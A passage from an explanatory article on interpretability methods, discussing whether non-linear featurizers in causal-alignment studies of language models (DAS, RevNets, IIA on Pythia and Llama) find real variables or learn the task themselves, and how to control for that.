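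The researchers also tried to align the two-equality model with a small network whose weights were still random. The most flexible map scored over 80% at the first layer, although the network had learned nothing about equality. Simpler maps reached high scores only as training progressed.

The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The causal model had one variable, the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is the first name or the second. They made all swaps in the middle layer. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but the RevNet aligned the causal model with every size. With random weights, the alignment was near-perfect at every size, and the two smallest models aligned less well after training. The researchers suggest that late in training these models' activations become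 concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the RevNet to extract.

These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The proof's construction suggests why. A swap between two different inputs creates a mixed list that no ordinary input produces, so the map can send it to an activation that gives the right answer, even if the network answers both original inputs wrongly.

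The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% at every step tested, including before training began. A four-layer one did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000. One- and two-layer RevNets reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. As the model learned the task, less flexible featurizers could find the variable.

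All of these scores come from test examples not used in training. In a further experiment, the training and test sets shared no names, and the IIA on the test set was low. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than the order of names in general.

### The shared-task featurizers

Non-linear methods have also reached the benchmark. One team entered the variable-localisation track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, with two extensions of DAS. In the first, the features x pass through a small network after the swap has mixed them:

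x̂ = tanh( W_d · GeLU( W_u · x ) )

W_u and W_d are learned matrices, GeLU is a smoother version of ReLU, and tanh maps each value to between −1 and 1. The second, called an orthogonal non-linear projection, keeps only the tanh. The table gives the mean IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Arad and colleagues, who organised the task, reported these results. A dash means the team submitted no result.

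| Variable and model | DAS | Tanh only | Small network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 75% (83%) | 84% (89%) | 83% (89%) |
| Country, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% (64%) | 70% (79%) | 70% (78%) |
| Language, Llama 3.1 8B | 63% (70%) | 72% (79%) | 72% (79%) |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | 77% (91%) | – | 81% (94%) |
| Answer letter, Llama 3.1 8B | 94% (100%) | – | 95% (100%) |
| Answer position, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 78% (100%) | 78% (100%) | 81% (100%) |
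| Answer letter, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 86% (95%) | 90% (98%) | 89% (98%) |
| Carry, Llama 3.1 8B | 54% (65%) | 53% (65%) | – |

The gains are much smaller for multiple choice than for city attributes, and there is again no gain for the carry. The small network barely improves on the tanh, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on a very flexible map.

Arad and colleagues are cautious about the gains. Citing *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they warn that non-linear featurizers are expressive enough to find potentially any feature, including ones the model doesn't have, much as probes can memorise their labels. They ask for further controls to show that the model contains the variable and that the featurizer hasn't learned it by itself.

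This worry is less serious for these two entries because, according to Arad and colleagues, the small network is active only during training. If the tanh is also active only during training, the swaps behind the reported scores are linear and the theorem does not apply to them. The gains would then mean that ordinary DAS training had missed better subspaces. The organisers also describe the entries' projections as low-dimensional, whereas the DAS baseline for city attributes used 512 directions in Llama, so a better subspace size k may explain part of the difference. Training ordinary DAS with the entries' k would show how much.

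### Ways to limit the map

Linear maps can miss variables that a network uses, but without the restriction to linear maps there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, named after this problem, recommends deciding case by case. If there is reason to believe that a variable has a linear representation, the map should be linear. Otherwise, the researchers see no alternative to studying how IIA changes with the map's complexity.

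One practical argument for linear maps is that the next component in a network usually starts by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix, so it can read a linearly stored variable immediately. If a featurizer needs eight layers to extract a variable, it may be performing a computation that the rest of the network never does. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model fits this argument, since the linear IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. The researchers say this inclines them to think the variable is linear there, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Using a method that assumes linearity to prove that the representation is linear would also be circular.

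Linear maps don't remove the problem entirely. In the same experiments, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn some of the task. A linear swap can also work through a direction that is dormant on ordinary inputs (see the section on unnatural pathways). Researchers who report a linear result should therefore state linearity as an assumption and describe a low score as a failure to find a linear subspace. The small GRUs, for example, did store the tokens despite the 0% score.

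Plotting IIA against complexity gives more information than testing any single map. For Pythia, the eight-layer RevNet alone would suggest that the model had the variable from the start. Adding the linear map and the smaller RevNets shows that the variable became easier to extract during training. But the plot doesn't provide a cutoff, and its horizontal axis is partly arbitrary. A RevNet can gain flexibility through more layers, wider layers or a larger set of swapped features, which have no common scale. The number of parameters isn't a reliable scale either, because in the onion case the linear and non-linear maps had about the same number of parameters but very different forms.

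A more direct check is to train the same kind of featurizer on the same pairs, using an untrained network with the same architecture, and compare the scores. If the featurizer scores near 100% on both networks, as the eight-layer RevNet did, its score on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced. This control takes much less compute than training the network itself, and every localisation that uses a non-linear featurizer should include it.

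The difference between the trained and untrained scores doesn't measure how much the network has learned. For the two smallest Pythia models, the difference is negative. A random network preserves its input in a form that may be easier for a map to use, while a trained network may have compressed details it doesn't need. The control is most useful when the untrained score is low, because a low score rules out the possibility that the map could solve the task from any activations that preserve the input.

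A strict held-out test can catch memorisation that an ordinary split misses, as the experiment with new names shows (see the earlier discussion of city names). But a map that has learned the rule itself will still pass. In the equality task, the inputs are random vectors, so the RevNet had never seen the objects in the test set, yet it scored over 80% on an untrained network, presumably because it had learned something general about equality.

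Researchers had a very similar argument about probes. A more complex probe extracts more information, but a complex enough one learns the task instead of revealing what the network represents. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists several proposed remedies, none of which settled the dispute. Hewitt and Liang used the control tasks described earlier. Pimentel and colleagues reported the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Voita and Titov used minimum description length, which scores a probe by how compactly the labels can be encoded with it, so both errors and complexity worsen its score. Others trained probes without labels.

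In an intervention, the network's own later layers have to produce the answer. The theorem shows that this isn't a sufficient safeguard, because a sufficiently flexible map can produce an activation that makes those layers give any required answer. The dispute over probing therefore applies to swaps too, and its remedies need some adaptation. For example, a control with arbitrary targets can show that a RevNet is able to learn a rule the network doesn't follow, but it can't show whether the RevNet did so with the real variable.

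The onion study suggests that specifying the non-linear form before training the map is more promising. Csordás and colleagues had reason to expect a code based on magnitude because they had seen the gates close gradually. Their map had a definite structure, it did much worse on networks with a different kind of gating, and removing its exponential term cut the accuracy to 21%. Using a RevNet involves no comparable prediction about how the network stores the variable, so its success is much harder to interpret. But specifying the form in advance requires a good guess about it, and nobody has one yet for most concepts in large language models.
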